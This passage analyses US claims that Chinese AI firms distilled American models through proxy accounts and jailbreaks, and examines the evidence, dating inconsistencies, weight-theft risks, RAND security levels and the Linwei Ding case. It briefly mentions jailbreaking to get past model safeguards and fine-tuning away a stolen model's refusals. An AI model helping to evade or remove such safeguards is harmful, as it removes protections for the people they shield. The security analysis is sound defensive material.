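Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the memorandum, known as NSTM-4, to federal agencies on 23 April. LatestLY's *US Flags Industrial-scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* quotes him as writing that the government "has information indicating" that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He named no company but said the entities used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, which hide the real customer, and jailbreaking, which means wording requests to get past a model's safeguards.

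"Principally based in China" gives a location and does not mention the Chinese state, but some early coverage implied state involvement. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* described the culprits as "China-backed actors", and Defense One (2026) reported an accusation against "China and other foreign entities". Kratsios also went further on X, writing that the United States "has evidence", according to MeriTalk. "Evidence" suggests that somebody has weighed the material, while "information" can mean a single unchecked report. Officials may, however, choose their words less carefully on X than in a memo.

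Kratsios also conceded that the copies fall short of the originals. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), the memo describes products that perform comparably on selected benchmarks at lower cost.

The State Department sent its cable to American diplomatic posts a day later. According to Reuters (Satter, 2026), it instructed diplomats to warn foreign governments about using models distilled from American ones, and to "lay the groundwork" for further action. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and mentioned a separate démarche, a formal diplomatic protest, for Beijing. The cable was meant to persuade other governments, so it should not be read as an intelligence assessment.

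Anthropic had accused the same three companies two months earlier, and the memo's figure of tens of thousands of accounts is similar to Anthropic's count of about 24,000. The government may have confirmed Anthropic's findings from its own sources, or it may have repeated them. If it repeated them, the memo and the cable add an endorsement but no new evidence. Intelligence analysts call it circular reporting when one source looks like several because others have repeated it.

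The cable also claimed that distillation campaigns "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. But a student model can lose its teacher's safeguards without anyone deciding to remove them. Engineers who want useful answers discard refusals from the training data, and filters that run outside the teacher model leave little trace in the text it produces. Missing safeguards in a Chinese model are therefore poor evidence that anyone removed them deliberately.

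On 22 July Kratsios wrote on X that the US government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop Kimi K3. He added that Moonshot had built a "sophisticated internal platform" that switched between access methods to avoid detection, as quoted in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. Chow notes in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026) that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3.

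The NSA, CISA and FBI published the fullest account on 8 September, in advisory AA26-251A. They say six companies extracted billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests, starting no later than late 2024. The table's details for Z.ai come from Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

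| Company | Period | Some of the American models named | What the data was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 | R1 and V3: reasoning, writing, legal tasks |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | GPT-4o, GPT-5 Pro, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kimi K2 and K3: software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | GPT-5, Claude 4 | Qwen: software engineering, customer service, image creation |
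| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro | M2: reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Step 4: coding, agents |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Chain-of-thought reasoning |

This list overlaps with the one Anthropic published two days later, but StepFun, a Shanghai developer, appears only in the agencies' list, and Xiaomi and SenseTime appear only in Anthropic's. The agencies evidently had some source besides Anthropic, although it could have been another American developer.

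Their most ambitious claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

### What "likely" means

The agencies write that the six companies acted "Likely with Chinese government awareness". Intelligence agencies have tried for decades to give words like "likely" a fixed meaning. In 1951 an American estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior analyst who had worked on it, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. They had all agreed on the sentence, but their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

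Intelligence Community Directive 203, the American standard for analytic writing, now ties each expression to a range:

| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts state their confidence in a judgement separately from its likelihood, usually as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of their sources and reasoning. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%, while someone who has never seen the coin might give the same figure with low confidence, because one new fact could change it. Agencies can also express different levels of confidence in a joint document. In their January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the American election,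 the CIA and FBI had high confidence in one judgement, while the NSA had moderate confidence in it.

On the directive's scale, "likely" leaves a 20% to 45% chance that the Chinese government did not know. This reading is reasonable but not certain, because the directive doesn't bind CISA, a cyber defence agency outside the intelligence community. The agencies attach no confidence level to the phrase. They apply "likely" only to the government's awareness and state the distillation itself as fact.

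A ministry can know about copying that it never ordered, so saying it was aware is a much weaker claim than saying it directed the copying. Awareness doesn't even show that officials tolerated the copying unless they could have stopped it and chose not to. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* lists warnings about Russian "state-sponsored" cyber threats among the three agencies' earlier joint work. TechRadar's *FBI, NSA warn Chinese AI companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba* suggests that readers could find Beijing's "blessing" between the lines, but agencies that call other operations state-sponsored would probably have used the term here if they could support it.

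Beijing also almost certainly had some awareness of the collection by September, because Washington had told it. The cable mentions the démarche in April. NDTV reports that American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July and warned that some of the collection could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitment. The agencies' claim therefore adds information mainly about the period before 2026. It would also help to know whether officials knew only that engineers distil models or also knew about the thousands of false accounts.

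Chinese officials had at least one ordinary way to find out whether companies were training on the outputs of American models. China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI require companies that offer such services to the public to explain the source, scale and type of their training data when a regulator asks. A regulator may never have asked, but one that did could have learned about the outputs without having encouraged anyone to collect them.

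### From a stream of requests to a state

The full accusation links a set of requests to a government in several steps. Suppose Calder's investigators are 95% sure that certain requests belong to an organised collection campaign. If they do, the investigators are 90% sure that Brenta ran it. If Brenta did, they think it 80% likely that the answers went into Plover, and if so, 65% likely that Brenta's government knew. The probability of the whole story is

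0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.65 ≈ 0.44

so it is slightly more likely to be false than true, although every step seemed better than even. The investigators could still act on the first two steps, which together have a probability of about 86%.

| Link | What the public has | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to a group of accounts | Counts and descriptions of usage patterns | Logs that an independent examiner can inspect |
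| Accounts to a company | Anthropic's metadata matches; the agencies' assertion | Payment records, or testimony from a reseller or employee |
| Company to a trained model | Odd behaviour in the model; the agencies' assertion | Training records, or marked answers that reappear in the model |
| Company to the state | "Likely" awareness | Dated orders, contracts or reports to officials |

For the first link, the agencies list warning signs such as accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once. Each sign also fits some honest customers, such as a startup whose software agents work overnight. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, compared detection to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack" in an interview for *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026).

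Even an accurate detector can flag more legitimate accounts than distillers' accounts. Suppose Calder has ten million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging only 0.5% of the rest. It will flag 22,500 distillers' accounts and almost 50,000 legitimate ones, so only 31% of the flagged accounts will belong to distillers. Evidence that ties accounts together, such as an identical hidden instruction in thousands of them, is therefore much stronger than any sign found in a single account. Anthropic had that kind of evidence against Alibaba. The agencies may have it too, but they have not published account counts for each company that could be compared with Anthropic's.

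The second link is harder to establish because the resellers described earlier, which the agencies call "transfer stations", mix requests from many customers. An account therefore doesn't identify the company behind a request.

A government can collect evidence that a provider can't. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, and the FBI can demand payment records from American firms. Some details in the advisory look like inside knowledge. The agencies describe systems that switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one, and checks that companies use to detect whether a provider has tampered with its answers. Any single provider would see only fragments of this. Some of the skills attributed to DeepSeek's campaign also have strange names, such as "API rule-driven tasks" and "Functional creation optimization". These could be translated labels from Chinese project files,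 though that is a guess. Providers might have worked out much of the rest by pooling their records.

Outsiders can look for evidence on the third link by examining the finished models. Soon after K3's release, users shared a screenshot in which it called itself Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. A repeated pattern is better evidence than one screenshot, and this one makes it plausible that K3's training data contained text written by Claude.

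The pattern does not show how Moonshot got that text. People post conversations with Claude online, where any developer can scrape them, and data vendors sell them. The pattern also doesn't show whether the text came from Fable or from the older Claude models that Anthropic had accused Moonshot in February of distilling.

Because K3's weights are published, anyone can run a sharper test by calculating the penalty, −log p, that K3 assigns to a piece of text. If K3 trained on Fable's answers, it should assign them an unusually low penalty compared with similar answers from other models. The comparison is convincing only if the tester has the answers that Anthropic served to suspect accounts, and Anthropic alone holds those. A provider could also give suspect accounts answers with a harmless but distinctive oddity. If the oddity later appeared in a rival's model, that would nearly prove the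 third link. No one has published such a result for the models named in the advisory.

### Dates that do not fit

The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September. No one could have collected answers from Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025.

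The original V3 and R1 are an even worse match. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve American models came out after both, so their answers cannot have been used to train either.

Later versions resolve much of this. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and the final form of V3.2 in December. If the agencies use "R1 and V3" as names for families of models, V3.2 could have learned from GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5. The MiniMax entry also suggests that the agencies use names this way. They say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. MiniMax released an updated version, M2.1, in December.

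The family explanation accounts for the list of models but not the period. Either DeepSeek's campaign continued well past mid-2025 or the list includes models it did not distil during the campaign described. The end date seems more likely to be wrong, especially since Anthropic reports DeepSeek traffic as late as July 2026.

The lists contain other oddities. Moonshot's list includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", Google's nickname for the same model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download, so Moonshot needed no false account to use it. MiniMax's list includes Claude Code, a coding tool rather than a model. These entries look as if somebody copied them from a menu of available services or from internal project notes. If so, the lists may show what engineers could access, which is not always what they trained on. The oddities suggest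 that nobody checked the lists carefully against public release dates, but they don't make the central accusation false.

The claim about Fable and K3 is harder to judge. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, but a suspension interrupted access for about 18 days. Moonshot presented K3 on 16 July, 37 days after Fable 5's release, and Fable 5 had been available for only about 19 of those days.

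Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, counted even fewer days. According to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi"偷师"Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, he dated Fable's release to 1 July and K3's to 15 July, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days deserved a Guinness World Record. His date for Fable is probably when the suspension ended. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 internally in April or May, but nobody has verified this.

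Kratsios said Moonshot distilled Fable "for the development of" K3, and the agencies say only that Moonshot took "significant" data. Xia is right that no one could build K3 from scratch in 15 days, but Kratsios did not claim that anyone had. A company that had finished pretraining in the spring could still add Fable's answers during the last round of fine-tuning.

That round can be short. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, training it on the 20 billion tokens in the earlier costed example would take at most 3.4 × 10²³ operations. A thousand Nvidia B200 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would finish in about four days. Both figures would be lower if K3, like many models of its size, uses only some of its weights for each token.

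Moonshot could also have collected the text in time. By Anthropic's figures, it averaged about 250,000 exchanges a day with Claude between May and July. Nineteen days at that rate would give a little under five million exchanges, or roughly 10 to 43 billion tokens at 2,000 to 9,000 tokens each. Moonshot would have had to direct nearly all its traffic to Fable, but MiniMax reportedly moved half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day. Moonshot could also have made small changes until 27 July, when it had promised to publish the weights.

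Given the timing, Fable could have improved K3 at the end of its training, but it is very unlikely to have been the main source of K3's abilities. Some industry experts raised the same doubt, according to *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026).

Anthropic owns Fable and holds the logs, but its own report on Moonshot, published two days after the advisory, does not say that Moonshot distilled Fable. Anthropic may have left this out to protect an investigation, or the government may know something that Anthropic does not. Until one of them explains, the claim about Fable rests on the government's word.

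### What the accused say

China's diplomats have mostly answered with general denials that give outsiders nothing specific to check. After NSTM-4, the embassy in Washington dismissed the White House's accusations as "pure slander", according to Uren. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called them groundless and said they smeared the achievements of China's AI industry, O'Brien reports.

In a September 2025 *Nature* article on R1, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that the base model's pretraining data came from web pages and e-books. They said some of those pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the model might have learned from them indirectly, but that they had not deliberately added synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of pretraining. During peer review, they also said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

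R1's published method gives this account some support. The researchers trained a precursor, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples, and it learned to reason at length. Other groups have since got similar results with similar methods. This suggests that R1 didn't need to learn from another model's reasoning, but it doesn't rule out that DeepSeek used such reasoning anyway.

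The two accounts conflict only in part. The agencies say DeepSeek was already generating training data from American models in late 2024, for R1 among others, and DeepSeek denies using OpenAI's reasoning this way. The accounts may not conflict on the later versions, because the *Nature* article does not cover them. DeepSeek could settle much of the matter by letting an independent examiner search R1's fine-tuning data for American outputs. OpenAI could also publish the evidence behind its original accusation.

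The dispute over DeepSeek's costs matters less than it seems to. The agencies call the company's figure of $5.6 million "misleading" because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. But DeepSeek never presented the figure as a total, and distilled text would be a small part of the costs it omits. At the price used in the costed example, ten billion answer tokens would cost $250,000, a tiny fraction of the company's estimated spending on chips.

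### How much of China's progress distillation explains

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were anonymous, and none gave figures. The factors also overlap, since distilled text is a kind of data.

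The agencies' argument from scale does not justify the word "core". DeepSeek reported pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion tokens of answers from American models would be less than 0.1% of that. A small share of the text can still matter a great deal, but counting tokens cannot show whether it did.

Even some supporters of tough action have been more cautious. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, written after NSTM-4, supports sanctions on the companies but says the public record "does not yet show how central it is" to any particular developer's work. The advisory draws a conclusion on this point without providing the evidence for it.

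Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (May 2026) is the most developed Chinese critique. Its best argument rests on two features of DeepSeek's model design that can't be learned from another model's answers. Multi-head latent attention compresses the information a model stores about earlier text, so the model needs less memory to run. Sparse attention reduces computation by having the model use only selected parts of that text. DeepSeek has published both, so outsiders can inspect them. The critique also credits DeepSeek with mixture of experts, in which only part of a model processes each token, but that idea is much older than the company.

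These designs show that Chinese developers do some original work. But the designs mostly make models cheaper to train and run, while the agencies' complaint is mainly about reasoning, coding and agents. A company could design its own architecture and still take much of its reasoning data from Claude.

Other parts of the critique are weaker. It credits the progress of Chinese models to high-quality domestic training data but offers no evidence, and Chinese researchers' papers describe using GPT-4o's answers. It also cites the popularity of Chinese models among developers, which isn't evidence of how the models were trained. Its charge of a double standard is partly fair. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna were trained on the outputs of GPT models, and few Americans called that theft. But these were university projects, and no one has accused their creators of running thousands of false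 accounts.

Researchers outside China have also objected to the claims about K3. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that some pointed to the lack of evidence and others to K3's technical innovations. The objection about evidence is sound, but the one about innovation has the same weakness as Fudan's, because a model can benefit from both innovation and distillation.

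The most telling evidence that distillation matters is the reported admission by ByteDance's founder that avoiding it was setting his company back. He had no obvious reason to support Washington's view. But we can't tell from one company's experience how much of another's progress came from training on the outputs of American models. Distillation has probably saved several Chinese developers time and money in building valuable skills into their models, but nobody has shown that it is the main cause of their progress.

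### Who gains from the accusation

American officials have a stake in these accusations. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said the campaigns threatened to "close the gap in advancements made by American companies", which is a commercial concern as well as a security one. The agencies also warn that better Chinese models could strengthen military and cyberattack capabilities, according to Asianet Newsable's *US agencies warn of China's 'industrial-scale' AI data extraction*. Kratsios accused Moonshot less than a week after K3 took first place on a widely watched coding leaderboard, and a day after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* reports that advocacy groups were pressing the White House for tighter chip controls.

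The government also had reasons not to make the accusation. NSTM-4 came out weeks before President Trump was due to visit Beijing, and Chan thought Trump might not want to "rock the boat". An accusation is a little more credible when it complicates the president's own diplomacy. But making it anyway shows at most that officials believed the claim or found it useful, and they could have done either on weak evidence.

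Secrecy makes the evidence harder to judge. An agency that had intercepted Moonshot's internal messages would hide the fact, because Moonshot would otherwise change how it communicates. But an agency with little evidence would publish much the same document. The companies and the government also share information with each other. Kratsios promised in NSTM-4 to tell AI companies about the tactics and actors involved, and the agencies want developers to share what they see. When Anthropic and the FBI next name the same company, outsiders won't know whether they are relying on the same source.

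A bill before Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would require the executive branch to disclose some of this. According to Just Security, the executive branch would have 180 days to identify the companies responsible and document any material help from their governments, and would report to Congress 30 days later. The Just Security article argues that the findings should include the role of distillation in each company's work. A finding that a government gave material help would be a much stronger claim than that it knew what the companies were doing, and officials would have to be able to defend it to Congress.

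## Theft of weights, code and expertise

If Brenta stole Osprey's weights, it would have the model itself, with every skill Osprey has on Calder's computers, and would not need false accounts or filtered answers. Calder could not see what Brenta asked the stolen copy or switch it off. No other route produces as complete a copy, but the weights still leave out much of what Calder used to make Osprey.

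### What a thief gets and what is missing

Calder's filters are separate software, so a stolen copy of Osprey would run without them. Calder also trains Osprey to refuse some requests, but anyone with the weights can weaken those refusals with a little fine-tuning. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) lists the loss of safeguards as one concern about theft, along with the development costs a thief would avoid.

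Stealing the weights would also give Brenta information that the API withholds, making Osprey a better teacher. Brenta could read Osprey's full chain of thought and the probability it gives to every possible next token. It could then distil Osprey into Plover with the original loss function described earlier, using as much text as Osprey could generate on Brenta's own chips.

But the file contains no training data, training code, graders or record of failed experiments. Brenta could fine-tune Osprey for new tasks, but it would need its own versions of all these to build a successor from scratch. The stolen copy would also lose its advantage as open-weight models caught up. In the British cyber tests described earlier, those models mostly trailed the frontier by four to seven months. If a similar lag holds for the next generation, anyone will be able to download a rough equivalent of the stolen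 model within a year.

Hardware limits what a thief can do with a stolen model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte of memory. A server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, a common configuration, has about 1.4 terabytes, so it could run the model for a small team, which might be enough for an intelligence agency to search software for flaws.

Offering a stolen model to the public takes far more chips than using it privately. Suppose 100 million people each receive 5,000 tokens a day, and one server can write 10,000 tokens a second. The thief would need about 580 servers, with over 4,600 chips, and more for busy hours. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that a state such as Russia could not compete with OpenAI on price because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. He makes an exception for a model that its developer has never sold.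 A state with few chips would therefore probably keep a stolen model for its own use.

### Why the size of the file helps the defender

The size of a weight file is easy to calculate:

size in bytes = number of weights × bytes per weight

A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte. Developers often store weights at two bytes, which doubles the size, or at half a byte, which halves it but loses some accuracy. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each.

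A thief working over a network has to send the stolen files out of the data centre. A byte is eight bits, so the transfer time is eight times the size in bytes, divided by the connection speed in bits per second. The table compares a terabyte of weights with 50,000 lines of training code, which take up about two megabytes.

| Outbound speed | One terabyte of weights | Two megabytes of code |
|---|---|---|
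| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | Under a second |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | Under a second |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | Under a second |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 16 seconds |

Calder can set a strict limit on outbound traffic because its customers mostly receive text, which is tiny compared with the model's weights. If its data centre has 100 servers that each write 10,000 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, it sends out about 32 megabits a second. Suppose Calder caps all outbound traffic near that level. A thief who took over the whole connection would need almost three days to copy the weights, and customers would notice that their answers had stopped. A thief who hid the copying in 1% of the traffic would need more than nine months, and Osprey would no longer be a frontier model by then.

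Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it tightened security for Claude Opus 4. Unlike the data centre in the example, real ones also send images and files, and developers regularly copy weights between sites, so those connections need separate protection. A cap also does not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive, since a pocket-sized drive can hold several terabytes.

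A cap doesn't protect code or documents either, as the last column of the table shows. A company can restrict access to one file and monitor who uses it, but its engineers need code, documents and conversation to do their work.

### RAND's five levels of security

RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, provides the most widely used framework for the theft of model weights. It identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking weights, according to a summary of the same title from Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The attacks range from stolen passwords and malicious code to compromised suppliers, physical entry and the recruitment of insiders. The report also estimates which attackers could carry out each one.

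The report sorts attackers into five classes by the resources they can put into one operation, and it defines five matching security levels. A company at level 3 can probably stop attackers of the third class and anyone weaker.

| Level | Attackers the company can probably stop | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
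| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten skilled people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups on routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their highest priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A country such as China therefore has no fixed place on the scale. Its agencies could treat a model as a routine target or as one of their few top priorities, and the budget grows a hundredfold between the two. The routine operation would be a bargain, since it costs at most $10 million and a frontier training run costs hundreds of millions. (Distillation can be cheaper still and requires no break-in, which may be one reason why companies use it.)

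Many of the measures for the lower levels are ordinary good practice. RAND advises developers to keep copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and to give fewer people access to them. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that weights were still sometimes stored on researchers' own machines and laptops, though the speaker expected developers to confine them increasingly to data centres.

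Level 5 requires much more, including networks with no connection to the outside world and physical limits on how much data can leave. Engineers are still working out the details. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in 2026, describes the opponents as institutions with expertise "years ahead of the public state of the art". Level 5 defenses are therefore hard to test, because a company can't hire outside testers who know the techniques it most needs to defend against.

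### How well companies say they can resist a state

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or just below it, citing two people familiar with security assessments of the companies. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If the report is right, a well-run criminal group might be able to breach either company, and neither could count on stopping even a routine operation by a leading state.

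Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that level 3 was "well below" what a company needs against an attacker like China. Months earlier, in the *After Mythos* memo, she and Covino had already judged most frontier developers vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals.

Anthropic disputed the assessments, objecting that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The objection is fair, because outsiders can't see most of a company's defences or weaknesses. Anthropic's actual security could therefore be stronger or weaker than RAND judged.

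Anthropic's own account is better evidence, and it supports the same conclusion. Faisal reports that in an August 2026 risk report the company called its security for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond not good enough. It said that sophisticated insiders, and states that chain together previously unknown software flaws, were "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer could yet meet that standard. The admission is credible because companies seldom volunteer that the product their customers value most is open to theft. The claim about competitors deserves less trust, since Anthropic can't inspect their systems and has an interest in not looking worse than they do.

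OpenAI has been less specific about which attackers it expects to stop. ProtoThema reports that the company called model security one of its main priorities and described several layers of protection, including AI tools.

Better security is slow and expensive, which helps explain the gap. Rosen told the Financial Times that companies would have to restrict employees' access to sensitive information, change their supply chains and tighten working practices, all of which could slow development. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

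### The case of Linwei Ding

An employee carried out the best-documented theft from an American AI developer. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 he spent about a year copying confidential files to a personal account. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes more than 2,000 pages on Google's AI chips, its networking cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. It does not list model weights among the stolen material.

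In 2022 Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a start-up in China, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. That November he circulated a document claiming experience with Google's computing platform and adding that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors alleged that an intern used Ding's badge at Google's office to make him appear to be at work while he was promoting the company in China.

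Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024. In February 2025 they expanded the case to seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Courthouse News reports that when Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the case, the judge ruled that prosecutors did not have to prove a government had sponsored or coordinated the theft.

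Part of the evidence linking Ding to the Chinese government at his trial in January 2026 was his late 2023 application to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, which encourages skilled people to work in China. In the application he promised to help the country reach an international level in computing infrastructure. Prosecutors also presented evidence that he meant to help two state-controlled entities. His lawyers replied that prosecutors had no evidence he intended to use the documents to benefit his company or the Chinese government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports.

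Chhabria called it a "real stretch" that a reasonable jury could have found the intent necessary for espionage, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*. On 20 August he overturned all seven espionage convictions and let the theft convictions stand, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. His order concerned what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, when he copied the files. Ding applied to the talent plan months later, so the application is weak evidence of what he intended then.

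On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, to one day less than a year in prison for stealing AI trade secrets. The standard range was zero to six months, but Chhabria thought this did not reflect the seriousness of the theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

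The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage convictions, and Ding is appealing his theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. A higher court could therefore still reinstate the finding that he intended to benefit China. For now, a jury and a judge agree that Ding stole the secrets, but the espionage convictions, which linked the theft to a state, have been overturned. Prosecutors had tied him to Chinese companies but not to the state itself, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

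On 19 October, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related firms under a trade-secret theft law that does not require a criminal conviction. It said that MiraclePlus had bought a stake in Zhisuan. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's achievements in AI had "nothing to do" with stolen secrets, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

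Strong protection for weights would not have prevented this theft. Two thousand pages of plain text take up only about six megabytes, and Ding was an employee with permission to read at least some of what he took.

### Intrusions and leaks

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and had taken details about the design of the company's technology. The breach happened in early 2023. According to the newspaper's sources, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, so the theft was of know-how rather than weights. Executives told employees in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. No outside investigator has published an assessment of that belief, so state involvement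 remains possible but unproven.

On 22 April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report that someone had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through a third-party vendor, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026). Anthropic had given access to only about 40 organisations in the United States and Britain, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. Neither account mentions stolen weights or names a state. Someone who can prompt a model can use its capabilities and save its answers, but normally cannot obtain its weights. The case is still worrying because the reported route ran through a supplier and so may have bypassed Anthropic's own defences.

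Weights have leaked from AI companies at least twice, with no known state involvement. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's first LLaMA models online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a compressed version of one of its models. In both cases the people responsible seem to have received the files legitimately rather than by breaking in. The public learned of both leaks because the leakers posted the files for anyone to download.

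### Hiring and returning researchers

A company can also acquire know-how by hiring the people who have it, which is usually legal. If Calder has tried ten expensive ways of training Osprey and nine have failed, an engineer who moves to Brenta may remember which one worked. Brenta can then avoid repeating the nine failures, even if the engineer brings no documents.

Trade-secret law forbids employees to take confidential files or disclose specific secrets, but it lets them use their general skill and experience. The boundary is blurry in practice, because engineers who leave still remember which approaches failed, and a former employer would struggle to prove that this knowledge shaped a rival's choices. California, where several of the leading American developers are based, also does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

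Several prominent researchers have moved from American companies to Chinese ones, which is as lawful as moving between American companies. Baidu recruited Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive, in 2017 to oversee its AI work. He left after a year and later founded MiraclePlus, the investor under sanctions in the Ding case. In 2025 Wu Yonghui left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent.

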